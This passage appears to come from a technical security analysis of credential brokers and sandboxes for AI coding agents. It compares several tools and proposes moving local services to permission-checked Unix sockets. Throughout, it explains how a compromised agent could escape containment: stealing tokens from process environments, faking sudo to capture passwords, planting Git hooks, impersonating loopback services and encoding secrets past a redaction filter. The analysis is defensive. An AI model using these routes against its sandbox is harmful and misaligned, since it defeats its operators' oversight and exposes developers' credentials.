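4. The agent sends its request to the proxy, with the placeholder where the token would go. The proxy presents its own certificate for api.github.com, which the agent's software accepts, so the proxy can decrypt the request.
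5. The proxy compares the request with the rule. If the host, method, path and header all match, it replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub over a second encrypted connection.
6. GitHub receives an ordinary request with a valid token. If the response happens to contain the token, the proxy puts the placeholder back before passing the response to the agent.

The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token only in the header or query parameter that the rule names, never in the request body. If it also replaced placeholders in the body, an agent could write one into a public comment, and the proxy would publish the real token.

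A program that ignores the proxy variables connects to GitHub directly and sends the useless placeholder. The token stays protected, but the program can send the agent's other data anywhere unless a sandbox blocks direct connections.

Replacing a header works only for web requests. Claw Patrol, a broker from the software company Deno, also handles SSH and Postgres database connections. According to Claw Patrol's *Security Model*, the broker logs in to the server with the real credential and connects the agent to the session. It can read the commands in that session. Deno's *Claw Patrol* gives the example of an agent that may query a production database but must never run DROP TABLE, which deletes a table. Deno uses the broker for its own operations but describes it as alpha software.

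### Reading the key and using it

Injection keeps the key out of the agent's environment and network traffic, but an agent might still read it from the broker's memory, from wherever the developer stores it, or from another copy on the machine. Before fnox fetches any secrets, it blocks other processes from inspecting its memory. But an unsandboxed agent can still run `fnox get`, which prints a secret. Varlock, a similar tool, also comes with a warning that its proxy runs as the same user as the agent and doesn't isolate files, processes or memory by itself.

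Even if the agent never reads the key, other programs may be able to make the broker use it. With NemoClaw, the weak point was Ollama, which answers any program that connects to it directly. GitHub requires a token to read private data or change anything, so a program without one gains little by connecting directly, but it could get that access by sending its requests through the broker, which adds the token.

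Infisical's *Local Agent Proxy* describes two methods of injecting credentials, which differ in what the calling program needs to know. In secret substitution, the program must send a placeholder, as in the GitHub example. In a header rewrite, the proxy sets the credential header itself on requests to a matching host, so any program that can reach the proxy gets the credential added without knowing a placeholder.

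An unpredictable placeholder works as a weak password, since a caller has to send it to trigger the substitution. The placeholder in Deno's example, `{{github_pat}}`, would be easy to guess. fnox generates a placeholder for each session by default, but developers can choose their own if a program expects a certain format.

### Separate accounts in Claw Patrol

Claw Patrol's local mode runs the broker under its own unprivileged account and the agent under a different one, normally the developer's everyday account. The kernel's file permissions therefore prevent the agent from opening the broker's database, replacing its program file or reading the access token for its dashboard, where an operator manages credentials and approvals.

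The broker's proxy, API and dashboard listen only on loopback. The developers say this protects against accidental exposure to the network, but that "UNIX user separation is doing the real work". They are right not to rely on loopback alone, because the kernel lets a program under any account on the machine connect to a loopback port.

The separation has two preconditions that Claw Patrol can't enforce:

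- The agent's account must not be equivalent to root.
- The agent's account must not be able to use `sudo`, the command that runs programs as root, without a password.

If either fails, the agent can act as root and read the broker's files. This probably happens on some developers' machines. On Linux, for instance, an account that can control the host's Docker Engine is usually equivalent to root, because the engine normally runs as root.

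A `sudo` password also protects less than it seems to when the agent shares the developer's account. An unsandboxed agent could edit the shell startup files so that typing `sudo` runs a fake version that records the password. Giving the agent its own account, separate from both the developer's and the broker's, would prevent this.

Older copies of the keys are another gap. A developer's machine usually has SSH keys and cloud credentials in the home directory before anyone installs a broker. Claw Patrol offers to import the credentials it recognizes and delete the originals, but the agent can still read any it misses.

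Several agents can share one broker. Claw Patrol gives each agent a profile listing the credentials it may use. It identifies the agent by the channel on which a request arrives, not by anything in the request. In local mode this is an "authenticated local channel", but the documentation doesn't explain how the authentication works. If it depends on the user account, or on a secret stored in that account's files, the developer's other programs could probably use the agent's credentials through the broker, though they still couldn't read the credentials themselves.

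The dashboard requires a password, even on loopback. On a fresh installation, whoever connects first chooses it, so a hostile local program could set the password before the operator does. According to the developers, the program would control only an empty dashboard, because nobody can add credentials before the password exists. The operator could then reset the password from the command line.

Claw Patrol's remote mode runs the broker on a separate machine, which the agent's machine reaches through an encrypted tunnel. The developers call this strictly stronger than local mode because even an agent with root on its own machine can't open the broker's files. Infisical also recommends a separate machine for the version of its proxy that several agents share.

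The agent's machine still holds a credential for joining the tunnel, and an attacker could steal it. Claw Patrol therefore ties this credential to the machine's public network addresses. An attacker behind the same router may still pass this check, because devices behind one router often share a public IPv4 address.

### Infisical's empty network namespace

Infisical's local proxy runs under the developer's own account. A single command logs in as the developer, fetches the secrets into the proxy's memory and starts the agent in a sandbox. Infisical argues that a permission boundary "between you and yourself would be theater", since the developer can read these secrets anyway. The sandbox therefore has to prevent the agent from accessing them.

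On Linux, Infisical builds the sandbox with bubblewrap, a program that gives a process its own restricted view of the system. The agent can read most files, but not those in the usual locations for credentials, including where Infisical stores its own login token. Infisical also removes the address of the ssh-agent socket and environment variables whose names suggest a secret.

The agent gets an empty network namespace, with no connection to the host's network. It can reach the network only through the proxy's Unix socket, which Infisical places in a temporary directory. The proxy looks up host names outside the sandbox, and lookups inside it fail. A program that ignores the proxy settings therefore gets an error, and an attacker can't hide stolen data in lookups.

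This also blocks harmless local connections. An agent can't test code against a database on the host's port 5432, for example.

Some Linux machines don't allow this arrangement. Stock Ubuntu 24.04 restricts the kernel feature that bubblewrap needs, so Infisical won't start the agent until the user changes the system's settings. If everything in the sandbox works except the private network, Infisical prints a warning and starts the agent on the host's network.

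The file restrictions still apply in this fallback, so the agent still cannot access the credential files or the keyring. But programs no longer have to use the proxy. One that ignores the proxy variables can connect to any server, and the proxy can neither block the connection nor log it. If a user has set Infisical to block all unlisted hosts, that rule applies only to programs that use the proxy.

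The fallback also opens the host's loopback services to the agent, though Infisical doesn't mention this in its warning. Infisical always tells programs to skip the proxy for localhost and 127.0.0.1. Those connections fail in an empty namespace, but on the host's network they reach any service that doesn't check its callers, such as Ollama.

fnox's `--sandbox` option uses a similar sandbox on Linux but has no fallback. If the machine can't provide the namespaces, fnox exits before it fetches any secret. This is safer for someone who starts an agent without reading the warnings.

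On Linux, only the developer's account can open the directory that holds Infisical's proxy socket, which keeps out programs running under other accounts but not the developer's own programs. On macOS, the proxy uses a loopback port instead. Infisical uses Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, to allow the agent to connect only to that port, but this doesn't stop other programs from connecting to it.

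Infisical requires a valid identity token with every request to its shared proxy. Its explanation of the local proxy doesn't mention a similar check. If there is none, a program running under another account on the same Mac could send requests through the proxy and have it add the developer's credentials.

The CA creates a further risk on macOS, where some programs ignore the environment variables and accept only certificates that the system trusts. To support them, Infisical stores its CA's private key in the user's home directory and, with the user's approval, marks the CA as trusted. The sandbox hides the key from the agent, but another program running under the user's account could probably read it. If that program could also intercept network traffic, it could impersonate secure websites to software on the Mac. fnox instead keeps its CA's private key in memory and deletes the public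 certificate when the agent exits.

### nono's session token

A third tool, nono, checks the caller at its proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. The sandboxed agent can connect only to the proxy's loopback port. According to its source code, nono generates a new token from 32 random bytes for each session and rejects any request without it. Like NemoClaw's proxy, it compares tokens in constant time.

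The agent gets the token in the environment variable NONO_PROXY_TOKEN. nono also includes the token in the proxy address it gives ordinary programs such as curl, so that they send it too. The proxy ignores the user name in these requests and checks only the token.

According to a comment in the code, the token "prevents other local processes from using the proxy". This is true of programs running under other accounts and of containers on the host's network, which can reach the port but have no ordinary way to learn the token. It is also true of a web page that finds the port.

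The token doesn't keep out other programs running under the developer's account. Linux lists the environment variables a process started with in /proc/<pid>/environ, which other processes of the same user can normally read. Yama's limits on attaching a debugger don't cover this file. The note-taking app's updater in the four-program example could therefore copy the token and make requests that look like the agent's.

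fnox also passes its proxy password in an environment variable, but its documentation is more accurate than nono's comment. It explains that the password stops other users' programs on a shared machine, but that programs running as the developer can read it.

Giving the agent a session token is less risky than giving it the real key. An attacker who persuades the agent to reveal the session token can use it only through a program on the host, and only until the session ends. A stolen key, such as a GitHub token, would work from anywhere until someone revoked it.

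### Anthropic's sandbox runtime on Linux and macOS

Anthropic's sandbox runtime limits which files a program can use and which hosts it can connect to. Claude Code uses it for shell commands, and developers can run other programs in it. Its proxy runs outside the sandbox and forwards connections to approved domains.

By default, this proxy doesn't inject credentials. It checks the host name that a program requests but doesn't decrypt the connection, so it can't change a header. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to get around the domain list through domain fronting, in which it names an approved host but reaches another one behind the same provider.

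The two operating systems enforce use of the proxy differently. On Linux, the runtime uses bubblewrap to put each command in its own network namespace, so the command can't connect to the host's loopback services. A relay inside the namespace passes traffic through Unix sockets to the proxies on the host.

On macOS, the command stays on the host's network, and a Seatbelt profile lets it connect only to the proxy. The effect on outgoing traffic is similar, but it depends on a list of permitted operations instead of a separate loopback interface. Some settings add to that list. *Secure agent setup*, a guide from the Apache Magpie project, which uses Claude Code, describes an option for certain macOS tools that opens another outbound route through a system service called trustd.

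On Linux, a sandbox needs additional protection for Unix sockets, because a network namespace doesn't remove socket files from the file system. The runtime can block these sockets with a system call filter, but the filter is optional in Claude Code. Without it, a command might reach the host's Docker socket if the socket's file permissions and the sandbox's file rules allow it.

The runtime always blocks changes to certain files, including Git hooks and shell startup files, according to Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, an audit of version 0.0.65 by the developers of a desktop application. This prevents the attack on Docker Sandboxes in which an agent plants a hook for Git to run on the host. The fnox sandbox also protects existing and future hooks in the working directory, but not those of a repository that the agent creates.

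The audit also found that each copy of the runtime's manager applies a single network policy to every command it starts, even if the commands have different file rules. If a program runs one agent that may connect to GitHub and another that may not, it needs a separate manager for each, in separate processes.

Claude Code's default settings protect less than the sandbox runtime can. The sandbox is off until the user enables it. If it can't start because a required package is missing or the system doesn't support it, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the user has chosen to make this an error. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* also warns that sandboxed commands can read files such as ~/.aws/credentials by default.

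Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic notes that local MCP servers, hooks and Claude's tools for reading and editing files run outside it. Blocking a credential file in the sandbox therefore doesn't stop Claude's file-reading tool from opening it, which requires a separate permission rule to prevent. Running all of Claude Code in the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine puts all of these behind one boundary.

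Claude Code can also inject credentials if the user sets this up. Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a third-party guide, describes a "mask" setting that gives commands a substitute value and has the proxy insert the real credential. A simpler "deny" setting blocks access to the credential.

Apache Magpie's setup protects a GitHub token in another way. It runs gh, GitHub's command-line program, outside the sandbox, where gh can read its token file but the agent can't. This makes gh a kind of broker. However, the command `gh auth token` prints the token, so an agent that can run it can get the token without reading the file. Docker uses this command in its own instructions for copying keys. A permission rule could block it, but the Apache project acknowledges that rules based on a command's text are easy to get around.

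Anthropic designed a narrower broker for Git in the hosted version of Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the sandbox holds a credential that works only with the broker. Before attaching the real GitHub token, the broker checks this credential and the requested operation, for example whether a push goes to the permitted branch. Someone who stole the sandbox's credential would face the same restrictions.

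### A container with one Unix socket

The container variant that Anthropic describes has no outside network access, and the host proxy's Unix socket is mounted inside it. Many programs can't use the socket directly because they accept a proxy address only as a host and port, so a small relay inside the container listens on a local port and passes the traffic to the socket.

The relay's port exists only in the container, where the agent and its child processes can use it. If the proxy listens only on its Unix socket, the host has no loopback port for other programs to connect to. They would have to connect through the socket file, whose permissions can keep out programs running under other accounts. The proxy can also get the caller's user ID from the kernel.

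This variant avoids exposing the host's other local services, which can happen when a container connects to a broker on the host's loopback. The proxy in fnox, for example, accepts connections only from loopback, so a container needs either a forwarder or access to the host's loopback interface. A container that shares the host's network can connect directly to other local services, so the developer would have to block those connections separately. According to fnox, its proxy refuses private addresses by default, but this only blocks connections made through the proxy.

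### Inbound connections to a sandboxed process

These sandboxes mostly restrict connections the agent makes. An agent may also run a server, such as a test version of a website, and other programs can then connect to it.

An earlier design of Grida's desktop application had this problem. It ran its agent software in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, and the rest of the application communicated with that software over a random loopback port. To let the sandboxed process open the port, the developers had to turn on `allowLocalBinding`, which applies to every port and can't be limited to one.

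Grida's *Agent sandbox wrap* acknowledges that the sandboxed process could therefore open any loopback port and accept connections from any local program. The outgoing proxy doesn't handle these connections. A compromised agent could open a port, wait for a cooperating program on the host to connect, and pass data to it, much as web pages passed data to Meta's and Yandex's apps.

On a Mac, such an agent could also impersonate a service that has stopped, such as Ollama, by claiming its port.

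The developers' audit found that, on macOS, `allowLocalBinding` in version 0.0.65 of the runtime also permitted outgoing connections to loopback, which would let the agent use unguarded services on the host. Connections to other machines still had to go through the proxy. The older Grida page, which predates the audit, also states that the setting doesn't weaken the restrictions on outgoing traffic, which was too optimistic for macOS.

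On Linux, a port that the agent opens is on the sandbox's own loopback interface, so host programs can't connect to it without a link between the sandbox's network namespace and the host's. For example, if an Infisical user's agent starts a test website, the user can open it in a browser on macOS but not on Linux.

Grida first protected its agent software with a new password at each start and checks on which web page had sent a request. The current design goes further by preventing the sandboxed process from opening ports. According to Grida's *Desktop agent authority*, the application's main process, which runs outside the sandbox, owns the loopback port. It accepts each connection and passes it to the sandboxed process, which can reply on that connection but can't connect elsewhere.

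Host programs can still connect to the main process's port, so Grida has kept the password. According to Grida's *Agent security*, the main process passes the password to the sandboxed process through standard input, a private channel between a program and the one that started it. It never appears in an environment variable or a file. Another program running under the same account would have to get it from a process's memory or from the application's interface, which is harder than reading nono's token.

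Grida stores the user's keys for model providers less carefully, in a file that only the user's account can read. This doesn't stop the user's own unsandboxed programs from reading the keys, although Grida lists it as protection against any other program on the machine.

### The tools compared

The table assumes that the sandbox is working and that Infisical's shared-network fallback is not in use. In the last two columns, "kept out" means a program can't make the broker use a key. The results come from the projects' documentation and code and from the operating system's rules for accounts and ports, not from tests of the running tools.

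| Tool | Key hidden from the agent | Other users kept out | Same-user programs kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw Patrol, local mode | Yes, if both preconditions hold and no older copies remain | Probably, but the local authentication is unexplained | Probably not, though they can't read the broker's copy of the key |
| Infisical on Linux | Yes, in the locations that the sandbox blocks | Yes, by the permissions on the socket's directory | No |
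| Infisical on macOS | Yes, in the locations that the sandbox blocks | Unclear, because the proxy uses a loopback port | No |
| nono | Yes, if the sandbox also blocks the place where the user stores the key | Yes, by the session token | No, because they can read the token |
| fnox with its sandbox | Mostly, but on macOS the system's Keychain stays reachable | Yes, by the proxy password | No, because they can read the password |
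| Anthropic's sandbox runtime in Claude Code | Not by default | Unclear if the user turns on injection | Probably not |
| Anthropic's container with one socket | Yes, if the operator mounts no credentials | Yes, if the socket's permissions exclude them | No, if the proxy runs under the user's account |
| Grida on Linux and macOS | Yes, from the commands the agent runs | Yes, by the password | Partly, but they can read the provider keys from a file |

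## How a local service can tell its callers apart

Most of the tools in the comparison keep out programs running under other accounts, but not programs running under the developer's own account. A token proves only that the caller has a secret, and a socket's permissions prove only that the caller runs under a permitted account. The agent and the note-taking app's updater can often pass both checks, because they run under the developer's account and can read the same files.

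### Bearer tokens

A long random token is too hard to guess, so an attacker has to find a copy, and a running system can hold several.

Devcontainer Bridge makes ports inside a development container available on the host. According to its security documentation, it, like NemoClaw, keeps its token in a file that only the user's account can open, so the user's other programs, which run under that account, can read the token.

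The tool also accepts the token as a command-line option, `--auth-token`. By default, any account on a Linux machine can list the arguments of every running process, so passing the token this way exposes it even to callers that the file permissions would have stopped.

The same mistake is easy to make with a token that is never written to disk. In *Improving a Coding Agent Harness*, joe-b-security describes a broker on a Mac that generates a random token each time it starts, and claims that another local process would have to read the harness's memory to use the broker. But the harness sends its requests by running curl. If it passes the token as one of curl's arguments, other programs can read it from the process list while curl runs.

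Unencrypted loopback traffic can also reveal a token. Capturing this traffic takes a privilege that ordinary programs lack, but Docker gives it to a container's root user by default. A container running as root on the host's network can therefore probably record tokens as they pass.

A program that can read a placeholder credential can use it, as with any other token. hoophq's *Cloak* moves a developer's keys to the operating system's keychain and writes fake ones into the project's .env file. The fake keys work only through a local proxy, which replaces them with the real ones. A program that reads the .env file can therefore use the developer's database while the proxy is running. hoophq acknowledges that Cloak protects "the credential, not the access".

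### Reading another process on Linux

Programs often receive a token in an environment variable and then keep it in memory. Linux decides who may look there with a series of checks, which the Linux man-pages set out in detail. When one process tries to inspect another, the kernel asks:

1. Do the caller's user and group IDs match all of the target's? If they don't, the kernel refuses.
2. Has the target opted out of inspection? A process does this by changing an attribute called "dumpable".
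3. Does the target have privileges that the caller lacks, or belong to a different user namespace? A user namespace gives a group of processes its own set of user IDs and privileges, and many sandboxes use one.
4. Does an additional security module, such as Yama, forbid the access?

A caller that has the CAP_SYS_PTRACE privilege over the target, as root normally does, passes the first three checks. A separate account is useful against ordinary programs because of the first check, which protects a service's environment and memory from the user's other programs.

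The fourth check depends on the operation the caller attempts. Linux distinguishes reading limited information about a process from attaching to it, and Yama restricts only attachment. According to the Linux man-pages, reading a process's memory through /proc counts as attachment (*proc_pid_mem(5)*, 2025), but reading its environment requires only permission to read limited information (*proc_pid_environ(5)*, 2026). With Yama at its default setting, the updater can't read an unrelated program's memory, but it can still copy a token from that program's environment, and even Yama's strictest setting doesn't prevent the copying.

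Deleting the variable after reading it doesn't reliably help either, because the environment file in /proc holds the values the program started with. Later changes made through the usual functions don't appear there.

A process is better protected if it opts out of inspection by changing its "dumpable" attribute. Its files in /proc then normally belong to root, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid(5)*, and the user's other programs can't read its environment or memory. A broker can do this as soon as it starts. Protecting the agent is harder because it passes its environment to every command it runs, and each new program normally starts with the attribute back at its default. A token in the agent's environment is therefore exposed again whenever the agent runs curl or a test script.

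When a sandbox creates a user namespace, the third check stops the sandboxed process from inspecting the user's programs outside it. But a program outside that runs under the account that created the namespace has full privileges over the processes inside, including CAP_SYS_PTRACE. Yama's default and administrator-only settings both let a process with that privilege attach. The updater could therefore attach to a sandboxed agent that it couldn't have attached to without the sandbox, unless the administrator had chosen Yama's strictest setting.

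### macOS and Windows

macOS restricts access to memory more tightly than Linux does by default. The kernel refuses any attempt to attach to a protected system program, according to Apple's *Runtime Protections*. For third-party programs, the target's code signature matters as well as its account. An ordinary debugger can't control a properly signed release version of an app unless the app's developer has included a permission that allows it.

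Older versions of macOS relied more on the user's consent. DSSW's *system.privilege.taskport* reproduces the rule in macOS 10.9 to 10.14, under which a program needed authorization to take full control of another program run by the same user. The rule never allowed control of another user's program. Apple has gradually added restrictions since then, but a script or a locally built tool may have less protection than a signed app. A token in an ordinary file is no safer on a Mac, unless another macOS privacy rule covers its location.

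On Windows, each process has an access list that by default generally lets programs under the same account open the process and read its memory, including its environment variables. Windows also gives each process an integrity level, and a process at a low level, such as one that a browser has confined, can't read the memory of an ordinary program. But two ordinary desktop programs normally run at the same level, so integrity levels don't separate an agent from the updater.

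### Unix sockets and peer credentials

A Unix socket doesn't need a secret, because the kernel checks the caller's account against the socket's file permissions. The service's developers have to set these permissions deliberately. According to the Linux man-pages, a new socket file starts with every permission for every account, minus those that the creating process's umask removes. The common umask 022 leaves write permission only for the owner, which would shut out a broker running under another account. A looser umask could admit every account on the machine.

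The service can also get the caller's identity from the kernel. The SO_PEERCRED socket option returns the process ID, user ID and group ID of the process at the other end, as they were when it connected. The caller can't simply supply a different user ID, as it could supply a false Host or Origin header. A client, such as a broker, can use the same option to check the server's account and detect an impostor before sending it anything.

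Peer credentials are good evidence of which account a caller is using, but weaker evidence of which program it is running. The service can use the process ID to look up the program file, but by then the process may have started a different program, or it may have exited and its ID may have been reused. A process can also pass an open connection to another process, and the service will still get the credentials of the process that originally connected.

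A relay can also hide which program is calling a service. Devcontainer Bridge, for example, can forward a host's Unix sockets into a container, although it forwards none by default. When a program in the container uses such a socket, the service on the host gets the credentials of the forwarding program. If that program runs under the developer's account, the service can't tell the container from the developer.

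Linux also has abstract sockets, which have a name but no file, so file permissions don't apply to them. A container with its own network namespace can't reach the host's abstract sockets, but a container that shares the host's network namespace can. A service that uses an abstract socket needs to check peer credentials itself.

### Firewall rules by user

Some services can listen only on a TCP port. Linux's firewall can then supply part of the missing check, because it can match a packet by the account that owns the sending socket. The nftables wiki's *Matching packet metainformation* calls this selector `skuid`. If a service listens on port 8000 and the broker runs under an account named `broker`, an administrator could add this rule to the chain for outgoing packets:

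`oifname "lo" tcp dport 8000 meta skuid != broker reject`

The firewall then rejects loopback connections to port 8000 from every account except the broker's, including root. The service doesn't need any changes. Programs running under the broker's account can still connect, and root can remove the rule.

The check works only where a packet leaves its sender. Forwarded packets have no socket attached, according to *libxt_owner.man*, the manual text for this match in iptables, the older firewall tool. A container with its own network namespace sends packets to the host much as another machine would, so the host can filter them by network interface or address, but not by account.

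The rule applies to a container on the host's network, but the container may be able to satisfy it. Unless the container has its own user namespace, its user IDs are the same as the host's, and Docker's default settings let the container's root user switch to any ID. That user could switch to the broker's ID and connect. A Unix socket would resist this attack better, since the container wouldn't have the socket file unless someone mounted it.

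A Linux firewall rule can use the `skuid` selector to match the sender's account, but it has to name the port and the account in advance. This limits its use for tools such as nono that open a new port for each session. In *Filter access to user process sockets*, a message to a Linux firewall mailing list, Schewe (2023) asked for a more general rule that would let each user's programs on a shared host connect only to servers running under that user's account, whatever ports they use. Such a rule would have to compare the sender's account with the server's, and `skuid` identifies only the sender's. Nobody replied in the thread.

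### Separate accounts, network namespaces and virtual machines

A separate account helps protect a service's port only when another control relies on that separation, such as socket permissions, a firewall rule or a token that only two accounts can read.

Running the service in its own network namespace removes its port from the host's loopback, so no caller there can connect, whatever its account. The broker still needs a way in. If the administrator links the namespace to the host with a pair of virtual network devices, the service gets an address that other host programs can normally reach too. The administrator can avoid this by putting the broker in the same namespace, or by running a small relay there that listens on a Unix socket with restricted access.

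A user without administrator rights can create the namespace by creating a user namespace first, but that user's other programs can then enter it and connect to the service. If the namespace has to keep those programs out, an administrator should create it.

Putting the service in a virtual machine doesn't identify its callers either. If the virtual machine's software forwards the service to a port on the host's loopback, every program on the host can still connect. Programs running under the same account as the virtual machine may also be able to read its disk file or control it. To protect the service from the user's programs, the virtual machine has to run under another account and accept connections only from the broker.

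### Should local programs be part of the threat model?

Many developers leave local programs out of their threat model, the list of attacks that a design should resist. The Devcontainer Bridge documentation puts "malicious code on the host" out of scope, arguing that such code "can already access anything on loopback" and that the tool "does not make this worse".

There is a reasonable case for letting a local service accept connections without checking who makes them. Developers expect to type a local address into a browser and see their website, and requiring a token or a special account makes that harder. Common tools such as SSH tunnels also open loopback ports without checking who uses them. A check that an attacker can pass by reading one file may give users false confidence, and the time spent building it could go into keeping hostile code off the machine.

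The argument mostly holds for an unconfined program running under the user's own account, which can already read the user's files and run the user's tools. The exceptions are resources that the account alone doesn't give access to, such as a service running under a different account or a password vault that is still locked to other programs.

The argument fails for a program running under another account. That program can't read the user's private files, and the port may be its only route to the data. It can access "anything on loopback" only where services have left out a check, so using that access to excuse a missing check is circular. The coworker or guest that Bui and colleagues describe is this kind of attacker. Even a laptop with one owner has other accounts, because databases and other background services often run under their own, and an attacker may break into one of those services.

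Similarly, a container on the host's network can reach the host's loopback interface but not, by default, the host's files. The person who chose host networking may not have meant to give the container access to a password manager or a model server. If the container also has the Docker socket or broad access to the host's files, it can get to those services anyway, so access through the port adds little.

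The argument is weakest for a program whose file access is restricted but whose loopback access is open, because someone has already decided not to trust it. In joe-b-security's harness, for example, the macOS sandbox blocks connections to other machines but allows every loopback port, so that commands can reach the broker. Sandboxed commands could therefore have connected to any other local service, including the language model used in the tests, which ran on loopback port 4444. In one test, a sandboxed command read the file of secrets. The harness replaced the secret with "[REDACTED]" before saving the output, but it matches only the exact text. A hostile command could have encoded the secret first, or sent it to another local program.

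Devcontainer Bridge's claim that it makes nothing worse is also too strong. A development container normally has its own loopback, and the tool copies ports from it to the host's loopback. A database that only programs in the container could reach may then become available to every program on the host. The tool also lets a container with the token request a listening port on the host. A compromised container could probably request the port of a stopped local service and pose as that service to the host's programs.

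A threat model that excludes "code on the host" rules out the guest account, the container and the sandboxed agent along with the user's own programs. It would be more accurate to specify which callers are excluded. For a personal tool, "unconfined programs running as the same user" is a defensible exclusion, and fnox's description of its proxy password comes close to it.

### The shared kernel

Infisical argues in *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* that no separation on one machine is good enough for a broker. It warns that if an agent and a broker run in two containers on one host, "a single kernel exploit voids the entire threat model". It recommends a dedicated host for the broker.

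Like container isolation, file permissions, peer credentials, user accounts, network namespaces and firewall rules all depend on the kernel to enforce them. An attacker who takes control of the kernel can bypass these checks and read the broker's memory directly.

But a kernel exploit takes much more effort than most of the attacks in the earlier cases. The attacker needs a flaw that is present in that version of the kernel and that code inside the sandbox can trigger. Updates fix known flaws, and a filter on system calls can block access to others. To misuse an open loopback port, the attacker only has to send a web request. Moving the broker to another machine protects it from a kernel exploit on the laptop, but an attacker can still easily misuse any unchecked service the developer leaves there.

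A second machine has other drawbacks. Someone has to maintain it, and each request has to cross a network. Infisical advises keeping the two machines close together, because an agent can make hundreds of calls in a row and small delays add up. The broker also needs a network port, with its own authentication and firewall. Some services are hard to move, such as a model server that uses the laptop's graphics processor.

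Infisical develops a broker and sells software for managing secrets, so it has an interest in the centralized design. Its advice still makes sense where agents routinely run code from strangers, or where a company's broker holds many people's credentials, since one kernel flaw could expose them all. For one developer with limited keys, a separate account and a guarded socket prevent the easier attacks with much less effort. Running the agent in a microVM is an intermediate option, because an attacker would need to escape the virtual machine before attacking the host's kernel, and the broker can stay on the same computer.

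### Moving a service from a port to a socket

The host with four programs from the beginning had a service on port 8000 that accepted any caller, and its broker refused to delete records while the updater deleted one directly. Suppose that the service supports Unix sockets and that the developer has administrator rights. The redesign takes five steps:

1. The administrator creates two accounts, `records` for the service and `broker` for the broker. The developer's everyday account can't act as either one without an administrator's password.
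2. The administrator creates a directory that `records` owns. Only `records` can create files there, and only `records` and a group whose sole member is `broker` can search it.
3. The service creates its socket in the directory and gives that group write permission.
4. For each connection, the service reads the peer credentials and closes the connection unless the user ID is the broker's. This catches a mistake in the file permissions, such as an extra member in the group. The broker checks in turn that the server runs as `records`.
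5. The service stops listening on port 8000.

The table shows the effect on each caller that tries to use the service directly. Callers are assumed not to have root's privileges unless otherwise noted.

| Caller | Port 8000, before | Unix socket, after |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Full access | Full access |
| Agent in its own container | No connection | No connection, because the socket file isn't in the container |
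| Developer's other programs, such as the updater | Full access | Permission denied |
| Program under another account | Full access | Permission denied |
| Container on the host's network | Full access | No connection unless someone mounts the socket |
| Program with confined files and open loopback | Full access | Permission denied |
| Web page in the developer's browser | Can try to connect, within the browser's rules | No connection, because web pages can't open Unix sockets |
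| Program running as root | Full access | Full access, after switching to the broker's account |

The redesign also makes the service harder to impersonate. Previously, any program could claim port 8000 when the service stopped. Now only `records` or root can create a socket in the directory, and the broker's check would detect a server running under the wrong account.

The updater may still be able to go through the broker. The agent reaches the broker through another Unix socket, and if the agent runs under the developer's user ID, that socket has to admit the developer's other programs too. The updater could then read a record, as the agent can, but the broker would refuse its deletion request and log it. Keeping the updater out altogether requires running the agent under its own account and having the broker admit only that account. Claw Patrol's local mode separates the broker from the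 agent in this way, but normally leaves the agent under the developer's account.

Some of the developer's legitimate tools will stop working because they also used port 8000. Those tools should go through the broker, or the service could offer a second socket that only reports its status. Reopening the port, even just for a status command or a health check, would give every caller in the table the access it had before.
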